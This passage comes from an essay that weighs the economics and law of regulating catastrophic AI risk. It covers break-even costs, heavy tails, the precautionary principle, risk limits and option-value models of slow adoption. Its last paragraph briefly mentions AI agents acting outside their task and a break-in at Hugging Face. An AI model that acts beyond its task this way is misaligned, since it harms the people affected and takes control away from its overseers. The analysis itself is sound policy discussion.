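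The main probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the danger is constant. Since more than half of humanity would die in such an event, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

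Shulman and Thornley then propose a programme of prevention that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to watch waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of an event that kills five people in nine lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
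2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at once and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme's benefits exceed its cost by a wide margin even on cautious assumptions. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, and that alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

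They argue that voters would throw out a government that demanded extreme sacrifices for future people. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people are willing to pay for their own safety, so it seldom recommends spending much more than that, though it still recommends far more prevention than governments now fund.

A supporter of the moderate argument can accept that lesson but not the whole calculation. Ord's 10 percent for AI is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and people who think extinction unlikely will reject it. Rejecting it doesn't change the final sum, which doesn't use the 1.85 percent. That figure only shows that there is enough risk to reduce by 0.1 percentage points, and Ord's other two figures still leave about 0.8 percent a decade without AI.

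A bigger problem is that the programme places no duty on any developer. Its itemised cost is about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion would go to AI research and policy work. Shulman and Thornley mention slowing down dangerous technologies, for instance by paying researchers well to do something else, but they put this among the measures that would cost the present generation too much. They also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures. Their paper is therefore a good argument for spending more on prevention but a rather weak one for a slowdown.

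A footnote in the same paper comes closest to the moderate argument. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this reduction means preventing one in five. The calculation doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented or considering extinction. Supporters of AI regulation have no equally good record from which to estimate the risk of an AI disaster.

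### Risk aversion and heavy tails

The break-even formula treats a 5 percent chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $25 billion. But people who buy insurance pay more than the average claim, because one large loss would hurt them more than many small ones that add up to the same amount. Economists represent this by assuming that each extra dollar adds less to well-being than the one before, and they measure the strength of the effect with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, losing half of one's income counts twice as much as its dollar amount, and losing nine-tenths counts ten times as much.

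Risk aversion hardly changes the result for the cyberattack. A loss of $500 billion is less than 2 percent of a year's American output, and if everyone shared it, the break-even cost would rise only from $25 billion to about $25.4 billion. The adjustment is large only when people lose much of what they have, either because a few victims bear the whole loss or because the catastrophe is enormous.

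A more serious fault in the illustrations is that each assumes a single size of loss. Disasters vary in size, and in a heavy-tailed distribution the probability falls slowly as the size grows. Suppose that a $10 billion cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of happening in a decade and that each tenfold larger loss is five times less likely. The chance is then 10 percent for $100 billion, 2 percent for $1 trillion and 0.4 percent for $10 trillion. The expected losses are $5 billion, $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion, so the least likely attack contributes the most. An analyst who stopped at $100 billion would miss four-fifths of the total. If each tenfold larger loss were twenty times less likely, the contributions would halve at each step and the analyst could safely ignore the extremes. Nobody has enough data on AI to know which pattern its losses follow.

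In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that under some conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no finite value. Weitzman argued that people cannot learn from ordinary experience how likely events far outside it are. An honest analyst therefore has to average over many possible models of the world, including some in which extremes are fairly common, and this makes the tail of the probability distribution heavier. Weitzman combined the heavy tail with a standard assumption about risk aversion, that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite. This result, known as the dismal theorem, implies that society should give up almost anything today to protect itself.

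Weitzman did not think people should pay an infinite price, so he added a limit, something like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows. In his climate example, which he admitted was extremely crude, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5 percent and above 20°C at 1 percent.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, thought the theorem applied less widely. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) used a simplified version to show that a heavy tail alone is not enough to produce the infinite result. In this version, the probability density of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a heavier tail, and α is the coefficient of risk aversion. Expected well-being is finite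 if k + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but not when α is 3.5 and k is 1.

He also found the assumption about zero consumption unrealistic. It implies that humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even if the probability has a million zeros after the decimal point. Societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available measure can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, their severity should not affect the choice between measures. In the break-even formula, the rule is worth nothing if d is zero, however large L is.

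Supporters of the moderate argument should side with Nordhaus on the dismal theorem, which does not hold when the loss L has an upper limit. Setting extinction aside limits L, unless they also expect a collapse that leaves survivors with almost nothing. They can still argue that a heavy tail makes the average loss larger than the typical one, and that a rule aimed at the worst cases may be worth more than it appears.

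### Taking extinction out of the models

Several economists have modeled AI as bringing both fast growth and a chance that everyone dies. Most of their results change by a factor of up to a hundred if the disaster instead kills one person in a hundred.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year it is used. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, society should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if it survives. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 percent and the total risk is about 4 percent. The answers differ because at a coefficient of 2 even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to well-being, so people who are already comfortable have little reason to gamble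 their lives for more.

If the yearly 1 percent chance is of a disaster that kills one percent of humanity, each person's yearly risk of death from AI falls to one in 10,000. Under the same formula, still with a coefficient of 2, the best choice is then to run the AI for about 50 years. The chance of at least one such disaster in that time, killing 80 million people, is almost 40 percent. When the risk is extinction instead, the best choice under the formula is to barely use the AI. The 50-year figure should not be taken literally, since the assumed growth of 10 percent a year favours the AI. The model also compares using AI with stopping, whereas a slowdown would postpone much of the growth without losing it.

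In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, their table gives about 0.28 percent (their text wrongly prints the fraction 0.0028 as a percentage). Extinction reduces all future well-being to zero in this model. If one person in a hundred died and the survivors enjoyed the growth, the planner would accept a risk a hundred times greater, about 28 percent. Raising the coefficient to 2 changes the result even more. The acceptable risk falls to about one in 90,000 for extinction and about one in 900 for the milder catastrophe. A supporter of strict rules who wanted to use this model would have to defend that high degree of risk aversion.

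A later paper, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), estimates how much to spend on making AI safer, which is closer to the question about rules. Jones starts from a value of life of $10 million. At that value, an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, more than a year's output per person. Spending is only worthwhile if it reduces the risk, so Jones multiplies this figure by the effectiveness of the spending. He assumes that half the risk is avoidable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade.

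Jones's estimate of how much to spend on reducing extinction risk from AI depends heavily on his assumptions. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend is nothing. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions, in which the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is usually also zero when the catastrophe would kill one percent of people. On his main assumptions, and counting only deaths, spending becomes worthwhile when the chance of such a catastrophe within the decade exceeds about one in four, or one in three by his simplified formula. Most probabilities that count as moderate are lower than that. The threshold is high because he assumes that removing a quarter of the total risk costs a full year of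 American output, or roughly $29 trillion. The rule in the illustration with 80 million deaths also removed a quarter of the risk, but it was justified only if it cost less than $400 billion. Cheap rules can therefore be justified where Jones's mitigation cannot, but someone has to show that such rules exist and work.

In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found it unclear what the money would buy. He also noted that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how AI develops. Some progress would then be lost or delayed, and no safety budget includes that loss. He also asked about catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power. A model that counts only deaths leaves these out, so setting extinction aside is not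 enough to make these papers an analysis of the moderate argument.

### How much does a rule lower the risk?

People argue much more about the probability of a catastrophe than about d, the amount by which a rule would reduce it, although the value of the rule depends directly on d. Almost nobody has measured d for AI. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it rests on judgement. If the true reduction is ten times smaller, the benefit under their cautious assumptions falls from $646 billion to about $65 billion, far less than the programme's $400 billion cost.

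If d is ten times smaller, the break-even cost falls from $25 billion to $2.5 billion for the cyberattack, from $65 billion to $6.5 billion for the epidemic, and from $400 billion to $40 billion for the 80 million deaths. The testing rule that cost $10 billion over the decade would then be worth its cost only in the last case. A rule that cost $1 billion would still be worth its cost in all three.

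Directly measuring how much a rule changes the chance of a rare event is impractical. To distinguish a 2 percent chance per decade from a 1.5 percent chance with ordinary statistical confidence, a researcher would need to observe more than 10,000 decades with the rule and as many without it.

The table shows how much of the risk a rule would have to remove to justify its cost in each of the three illustrations.

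| Cost of the rule over ten years | $500 billion cyberattack, 20 percent chance | One million American deaths, 2 percent chance | 80 million deaths worldwide, 2 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 percent of the risk | 0.4 percent | 0.06 percent |
| $10 billion | 10 percent | 4 percent | 0.6 percent |
| $100 billion | All of it | 38 percent | 6 percent |
| $1 trillion | Impossible | Impossible | 63 percent |

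A regulator may be confident that a testing rule removes more than 1 percent of the risk without knowing whether it removes 5 percent or 30 percent, but nobody can be nearly as confident that a pause would remove 63 percent. This difference in confidence is a better reason to begin with cheap rules than any particular forecast, because it holds even if the estimate of d is far off.

An estimate of how much risk a rule removes can also be too high by a much larger factor than it can be too low. A rule expected to remove a quarter of the risk can remove at most four times that much, which is all of it. It can easily remove ten or a hundred times less than expected if criminals switch to a model the rule does not cover. It can also raise the risk, and such a rule would not be worth having even if it cost nothing. If a restriction had kept capable models away from the people who found the PHP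 flaws in October 2026, attackers might have found the flaws first.

Expert opinion can partly substitute for measurement. The biology specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would cut the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 1.5 percent to 0.4 percent. Over ten years, that would lower the chance by about ten percentage points. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, at $1 million a life, the measures would be worth about $10 billion, and more if the epidemic were worse.

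This is a much larger cut than half a point, and it comes from people who know the subject. But they were estimating the effect of a package of measures, not a slowdown. Half of the package regulates companies that make DNA and would work at any speed of AI development. The estimate also depends on developers keeping control of their models, which they cannot do once the parameters are public. The ten-point estimate is therefore evidence for safeguards and screening, and cannot be applied to a pause.

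## Deciding when the probability is disputed

The break-even formula requires a probability, and people who disagree about AI seldom agree on one. In 2023 Marcus argued against those who would wait to act until the danger can be measured, writing that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction". He argued that nobody can precisely estimate the chance of a biological catastrophe either, and that this is no reason to skip precautions against one.

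Marcus's argument works against the claim that we should ignore a danger because we cannot estimate its probability. A government that does so behaves as if it had put the probability at zero. But the argument does not establish how much the government should sacrifice, and it would justify some precaution against any danger that nobody can rule out. In the same post, Marcus himself relied on a rough estimate to judge a drastic measure. He declined to support bombing data centres because he thought the probabilities were neither high enough nor imminent enough.

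In a comment on Marcus's post, Englander suggested first working out the probability at which the decision would change, then checking whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of it. If they don't, more forecasting is unnecessary. For example, the epidemic that would kill a million Americans would be a loss of $13 trillion. A rule that removes a quarter of the risk and costs $10 billion is worth adopting once the chance of the epidemic exceeds about 0.3 percent. If the rule costs $1 trillion, the chance has to exceed about 31 percent. Two people who put the chance at 1 percent and 20 percent should therefore both accept the cheap rule and both reject the expensive one. They need to settle their dispute only for rules that cost between about $33 billion and $650 billion.

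Englander made a related point in a comment on the blog AI Snake Oil, replying to a post that called for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. He agreed, but thought they should also help if the risk is high. The post predicted that restrictions would probably increase the danger, and Englander doubted that anyone who distrusts forecasts could be confident in that prediction.

Another commenter there, Malcolm Sharpe, pointed out that forecasts of AI risk have no baseline without safety work, because companies work on controlling their models as part of making a product that people will buy. For asteroids, a forecaster can estimate the risk by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. Two forecasters of AI risk may disagree only because they assume different amounts of safety work.

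### The precautionary principle

The usual answer to such doubts is the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". Its supporters often cite asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that authorities disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and that when the proof came, it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

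The weak form of the precautionary principle only rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is close to Marcus's claim, and it also doesn't specify how much a state should spend.

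The strong form of the precautionary principle requires proof of safety before an activity goes ahead. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 wrote that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when the science is unsettled, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Under this rule, an AI developer could not release a model, or perhaps even train it, before showing that it was safe. Marcus's pause is similar because it would last until developers had made their systems trustworthy.

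The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) called the strong form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids the precaution. A developer cannot prove that a new model will never help a poisoner, and a government cannot prove that holding the model back will never lead to a death, since defenders may need it too. If both have to prove safety first, the developer may not release the model and the government may not hold it back.

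Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form puts the burden of proof on firms, so that they study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. He says it neither ignores trade-offs nor calls for an end to all risk. It avoids the paralysis because only one side has to prove anything. Its effect then depends on the standard of proof. Requiring developers to exclude every possible harm would amount to a permanent ban on general-purpose models, while requiring them to pass a set of agreed tests would amount to an ordinary licence.

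In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still defends precautions against the worst case when the possible outcomes are catastrophic. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss matters, and that politicians may delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. He also distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

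Supporters of the moderate argument can use the points about neglect and delay whatever the probability is, but they have to be more careful when they appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1 to 50 percent chance cannot also claim that nobody can assign it a probability. The appeal to uncertainty fits Amodei's internet takeover scenario, for which he gave no figure, better than epidemics, for which a panel of experts gave one.

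Some philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule that needs no probabilities. One candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances.

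Suppose a law would prevent a $100 billion loss if a danger is real and would achieve nothing if it is not. Under maximin, a government should pay up to $100 billion for the law, the largest possible loss without it. Under minimax regret, it should pay up to $50 billion, because at that price passing a needless law and failing to pass a needed one would each cause $50 billion of regret. A government using the break-even formula would pay $100 billion only if it were certain of the danger, and $50 billion if it thought the danger 50% likely. In this simple case, maximin and minimax regret each set the same limit as the break-even formula would with a probability that few forecasters would accept.

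According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would therefore restrict maximin to cases where the likelihoods are unknown or very insecure, the threat is realistic, and the outcomes of the rejected options are unacceptable. People must also care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees. AI does not easily meet the last condition, because someone waiting for a cancer drug cares a great deal about what AI might add. For that person, the worst outcome of a pause is also unacceptable.

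### The claim that international law requires regulation

Governments might be legally required to take precautions whether or not they find the argument for precaution persuasive. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the possible threat of extinction. They conclude that precaution has become a general principle of international law because many treaties on the environment, chemicals and biotechnology contain precautionary language. In their view, the alarm among AI experts is enough to meet the Rio threshold of serious or irreversible damage.

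They argue that precaution is a duty and not only a permission, relying on an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The opinion tied precaution to the diligence that states owe wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They then connect precaution to the right to life, because human rights law has courts and committees that hear complaints. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle against Romania, finding that it had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

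The legal status of the precautionary principle is less settled than this argument requires. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel that knew of no authoritative international ruling recognizing precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars confine it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues would also like AI developers to bear the burden of proof, but in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer from a precautionary approach that the burden is reversed. They cite a dissenting judge in a nuclear tests case, who observed that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. This is a good reason to put the burden on developers by law, but it doesn't show that existing law does so.

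The weaker claim, that precaution can justify a rule, is easier to defend. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on the minority view of qualified scientists. A country that kept risky AI products off its market could use the same defence if a trading partner complained.

The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks the case against regulating AI for existential risk is "overwhelming". He argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, whereas experts don't agree that the danger exists, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the treaties call for cost-effective measures, and that finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection is different from weighing all the costs against all the benefits. They add that Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis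 draws on, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks of unknown probability. They also recall that Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when small island states refused to wait for conclusive evidence in the climate negotiations of 1991.

This answer shows that McGinnis cannot count on Sunstein's support, but it leaves his main question open, because finding the cheapest way to reach a level of protection does not tell a government what level to choose. If extinction is set aside, McGinnis can no longer dismiss the harm as speculative so easily, because AI-assisted hacking has already happened. But the benefits of AI could outweigh a limited loss more easily than they could outweigh the death of everyone.

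### Fixed limits on tolerable risk

Engineers often decide how much protection to buy by setting a limit on risk in advance. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its limits in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for workers. For members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for the good of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. HSE also set a separate limit for major industrial sites, where the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

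Aviation regulators use a much smaller number, requiring designers of large airliners to show that each failure that could destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators divided that tenth among an assumed hundred possible failures.

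A limit of this kind can help when people disagree about a probability, because they only need to agree on whether it is above the limit. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that kills a million people is 20,000 times lower than HSE's limit for one that kills 50, or 1 in 100 million a year. A 1 percent chance per decade that AI causes such an accident is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100,000 times the limit. That estimate could be thousands of times too high and the true figure would still be over the limit.

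HSE never proposed a limit for a million deaths. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the 50-death limit in proportion to deaths, but only to help staff assess chemical sites. HSE based the original limit on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the limit may not suit hazards as different as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. In its guide to the risks of nuclear power, now on the website of the nuclear regulator ONR, HSE also cautions that the same limits do not apply precisely to every industry. Safety engineers, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, complain that the limits are misused even in the industries that use them.

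Engineers can also calculate a chemical plant's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. Nobody has such data for AI, and no practical number of tests could show that a model's yearly chance of causing a million deaths is below 1 in 100 million. If a government enforced the extended limit, it would again be applying the strong precautionary principle, because developers could not provide the proof required.

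The limit is also meant for a single site, while the forecasts cover the whole world. Even the biology experts' lower estimate for a human-caused epidemic, 0.3 percent a year, is 30,000 times the extended limit for 100,000 deaths.

HSE's limit for individuals leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. If an event that kills a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 8 million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. A catastrophe at Marcus's threshold, which kills one person in a hundred, would exceed the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 only if its chance were more than about 10 percent per decade. Anyone who wants to use these limits therefore has to decide whether they object to the danger to each person or to so many people dying at once.

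A British company that stays below the limit must still weigh costs against benefits, and keep reducing the risk until a further step would cost grossly more than it is worth. The withdrawn HSE guidance mentions a suggested cost ceiling of ten times the benefit for the most serious tolerable risks. By that standard, the epidemic rule, valued at $65 billion using the break-even formula, could justify spending up to $650 billion.

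### Who may set the limit

Physicists faced this problem in 1999, when a few people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might destroy the Earth. The scenario that received most attention was that the collider would produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would start a runaway reaction and consume the planet. Two groups examined the danger and reasoned that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon and the stars were still there. One group calculated that the chance of catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life was less than 1 in 50 million, and called this a "safe and stringent" bound.

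In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent multiplied that bound by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The other group had written that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a remark it removed after Kent objected. Kent did not think the collider was dangerous. A bound only shows how large the risk could be, and he accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct. But he complained that physicists and administrators had decided for everyone else how much risk was acceptable.

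The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. The scientists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had produced no such estimate, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suspected Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

Kent tried to derive a limit from existing policy by the same kind of proportional scaling. British guidelines for nuclear waste capped the acceptable risk of killing about five people at one in a million a year. Scaled to the world's population, this becomes about one in a thousand trillion a year. For a million deaths, Kent's starting point gives a limit 2,000 times stricter than HSE's does, so the answer depends largely on the choice of precedent.

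He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the outcome to take part in the debate. This is difficult with AI, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. These experts can supply the evidence, but legislators or a public regulator would have to set the limit.

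Some physicists defended the collider by arguing that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of an asteroid impact that wipes out humanity. Kent found this unconvincing, since people do not normally accept an avoidable risk from others just because nature already exposes them to a larger one. He took more seriously the objection that a limit on risk may be too strict if it ignores benefits. AI offers the public more immediate benefits than a particle collider does.

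His question about certain deaths can take those benefits into account. A 1 percent chance per decade of a million deaths averages 1,000 deaths a year. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and few people want to ban cars, so many might accept 1,000 deaths a year in return for AI's benefits. Kent would add that a small chance of one enormous disaster is at least as bad as the same average number of certain deaths, and possibly much worse. A 2 percent chance per decade of a catastrophe at Marcus's threshold averages 160,000 deaths a year, and far fewer people would accept that from an industry in which they have no say.

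## What can be gained by waiting

A break-even cost or a fixed risk limit helps a government decide with the evidence it has now, but sometimes it can wait for better evidence. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the idea in a 1974 paper about whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back, but one that leaves it alone can still flood it later. A government that expects to learn more should therefore give some extra weight to the choice it can change later, even if it doesn't mind taking risks.

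Suppose a new technology has a 90 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −500, and nobody can withdraw it after release. Releasing it now is worth 90 − 50 = 40 on average. Waiting one period costs a tenth of the value. If the government learns the truth in that time, it releases the technology only if it is good, and the wait is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the government learns nothing, it releases the technology anyway and gets 0.9 × 40 = 36. With a probability q of learning the truth,

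value of waiting = 36 + 45q

This exceeds 40 once q is above about 9 percent. The government can benefit without proof of safety, because the same formula applies to a test that can only detect danger and does so with probability q when the danger is real.

Waiting is less attractive when the harm is less likely. If the chance of harm is 1 percent instead of 10, releasing now is worth 94, while a wait that is certain to reveal the truth is worth only 89. In this example waiting can be worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds about 2 percent, so people whose estimates are near the bottom of the moderate range may reasonably reject a delay that people who estimate 10 percent should welcome. Long waits are also harder to justify. Even at 10 percent, a wait of five periods is worthwhile only if it has at least a 55 percent chance of revealing the truth, and a wait of eight periods isn't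 worthwhile even if it is certain to reveal it.

The result also depends on nobody being able to withdraw the technology. Suppose instead that use would reveal the danger and the government could then withdraw the technology after only a tenth of the damage. Releasing it at once would be worth 90 − 5 = 85, more than the best possible wait. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's parameters. A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers within hours, although that would not undo break-ins criminals have already carried out with its help.

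### Adopting slowly while the evidence comes in

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology that can spread through a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, which they call a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to its power, and some sectors cannot switch back.

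People become more confident as time passes without a disaster. If μ is the probability that there will be one and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then after t quiet years

μ / (1 − μ) = initial odds × e^(−λt)

In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. No sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, according to the formula.

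If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth calls for slower adoption. A technology that improves faster also does more damage when things go wrong, and a society that expects enormous output in the future loses little of it through a short delay. This applies only in sectors where the damage would exceed the benefits; where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

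These numbers are illustrative. The two economists got the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so very little is lost in the early years of delay. The economists discount the future at 4 percent a year while the faster version grows at 3.8 percent, so its output a century from now counts about 82 percent as much as its output today, which makes permanent damage weigh very heavily.

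The model gives little support to a short pause. One quiet year lowers the probability of disaster only from 20 percent to about 19.2 percent, and ten lower it to about 13 percent. The new technology keeps improving while sectors wait to adopt it, so the model is about limiting use and gives no reason to stop training. Its weakest assumption is that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they also suggest studying alternative assumptions.

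Companies left to themselves would move too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They would also do so in the simpler example, where a company that bears a tenth of the loss values releasing the technology now at 85 and the best possible wait at 81, so it would never choose to wait. Companies may also adopt the technology first in the wrong places. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

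### When people learn by using the technology

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024; final version 2025), shows how much depends on that assumption about learning. In his model, a regulator chooses how widely people may use AI in each of two periods. Wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm, and full use is certain to reveal it.

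Let b be the benefit in each period, d the harm, which is larger than b, and δ the weight given to the second period. If the regulator can reverse adoption, it should allow full use at once whenever the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

and otherwise allow none. (The 2024 version prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own derivation gives a plus.) Suppose the harm is five times the benefit and δ is 0.9. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow AI only if the probability of harm were below 20 percent. One who learns from use should allow it up to about 32 percent, accepting an expected loss in the first period in return for the knowledge.

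If nobody can reverse adoption, the regulator has reason to be more careful. With the same numbers, the regulator should allow full use at once only when the probability of harm is below about 12 percent. If the probability is 15 percent, use should start at about 73 percent of full scale, and if it is 20 percent, at half. The table compares Gans's results for the first period with those for a regulator who cannot learn.

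| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the regulator would have allowed AI anyway; adopt faster, or make no change, if it would have refused |
| By studying AI in a laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if the regulator would have allowed AI anyway; no change if it would have refused |

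Irreversible adoption gives an optimistic regulator a reason to slow down even when people can learn only from real use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, therefore goes too far when it says that the precautionary argument "is turned on its head" in that case.

Gans mostly has in mind harms with some precedent, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His model suits some of them well, because no laboratory can show what happens to graduate hiring when thousands of firms adopt AI at once. It suits epidemics badly, because people might discover the danger only through a catastrophe. The model also assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, so that a small trial can do only small damage, whereas a single user with a pathogen could cause a very large loss. Researchers can, however, partly study this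 danger in advance, with laboratory trials like the one Active Site ran on novices. Agents that act outside their task fall between these cases. People learned a good deal from the break-in at Hugging Face, which did little damage, but more capable agents might have done much more.

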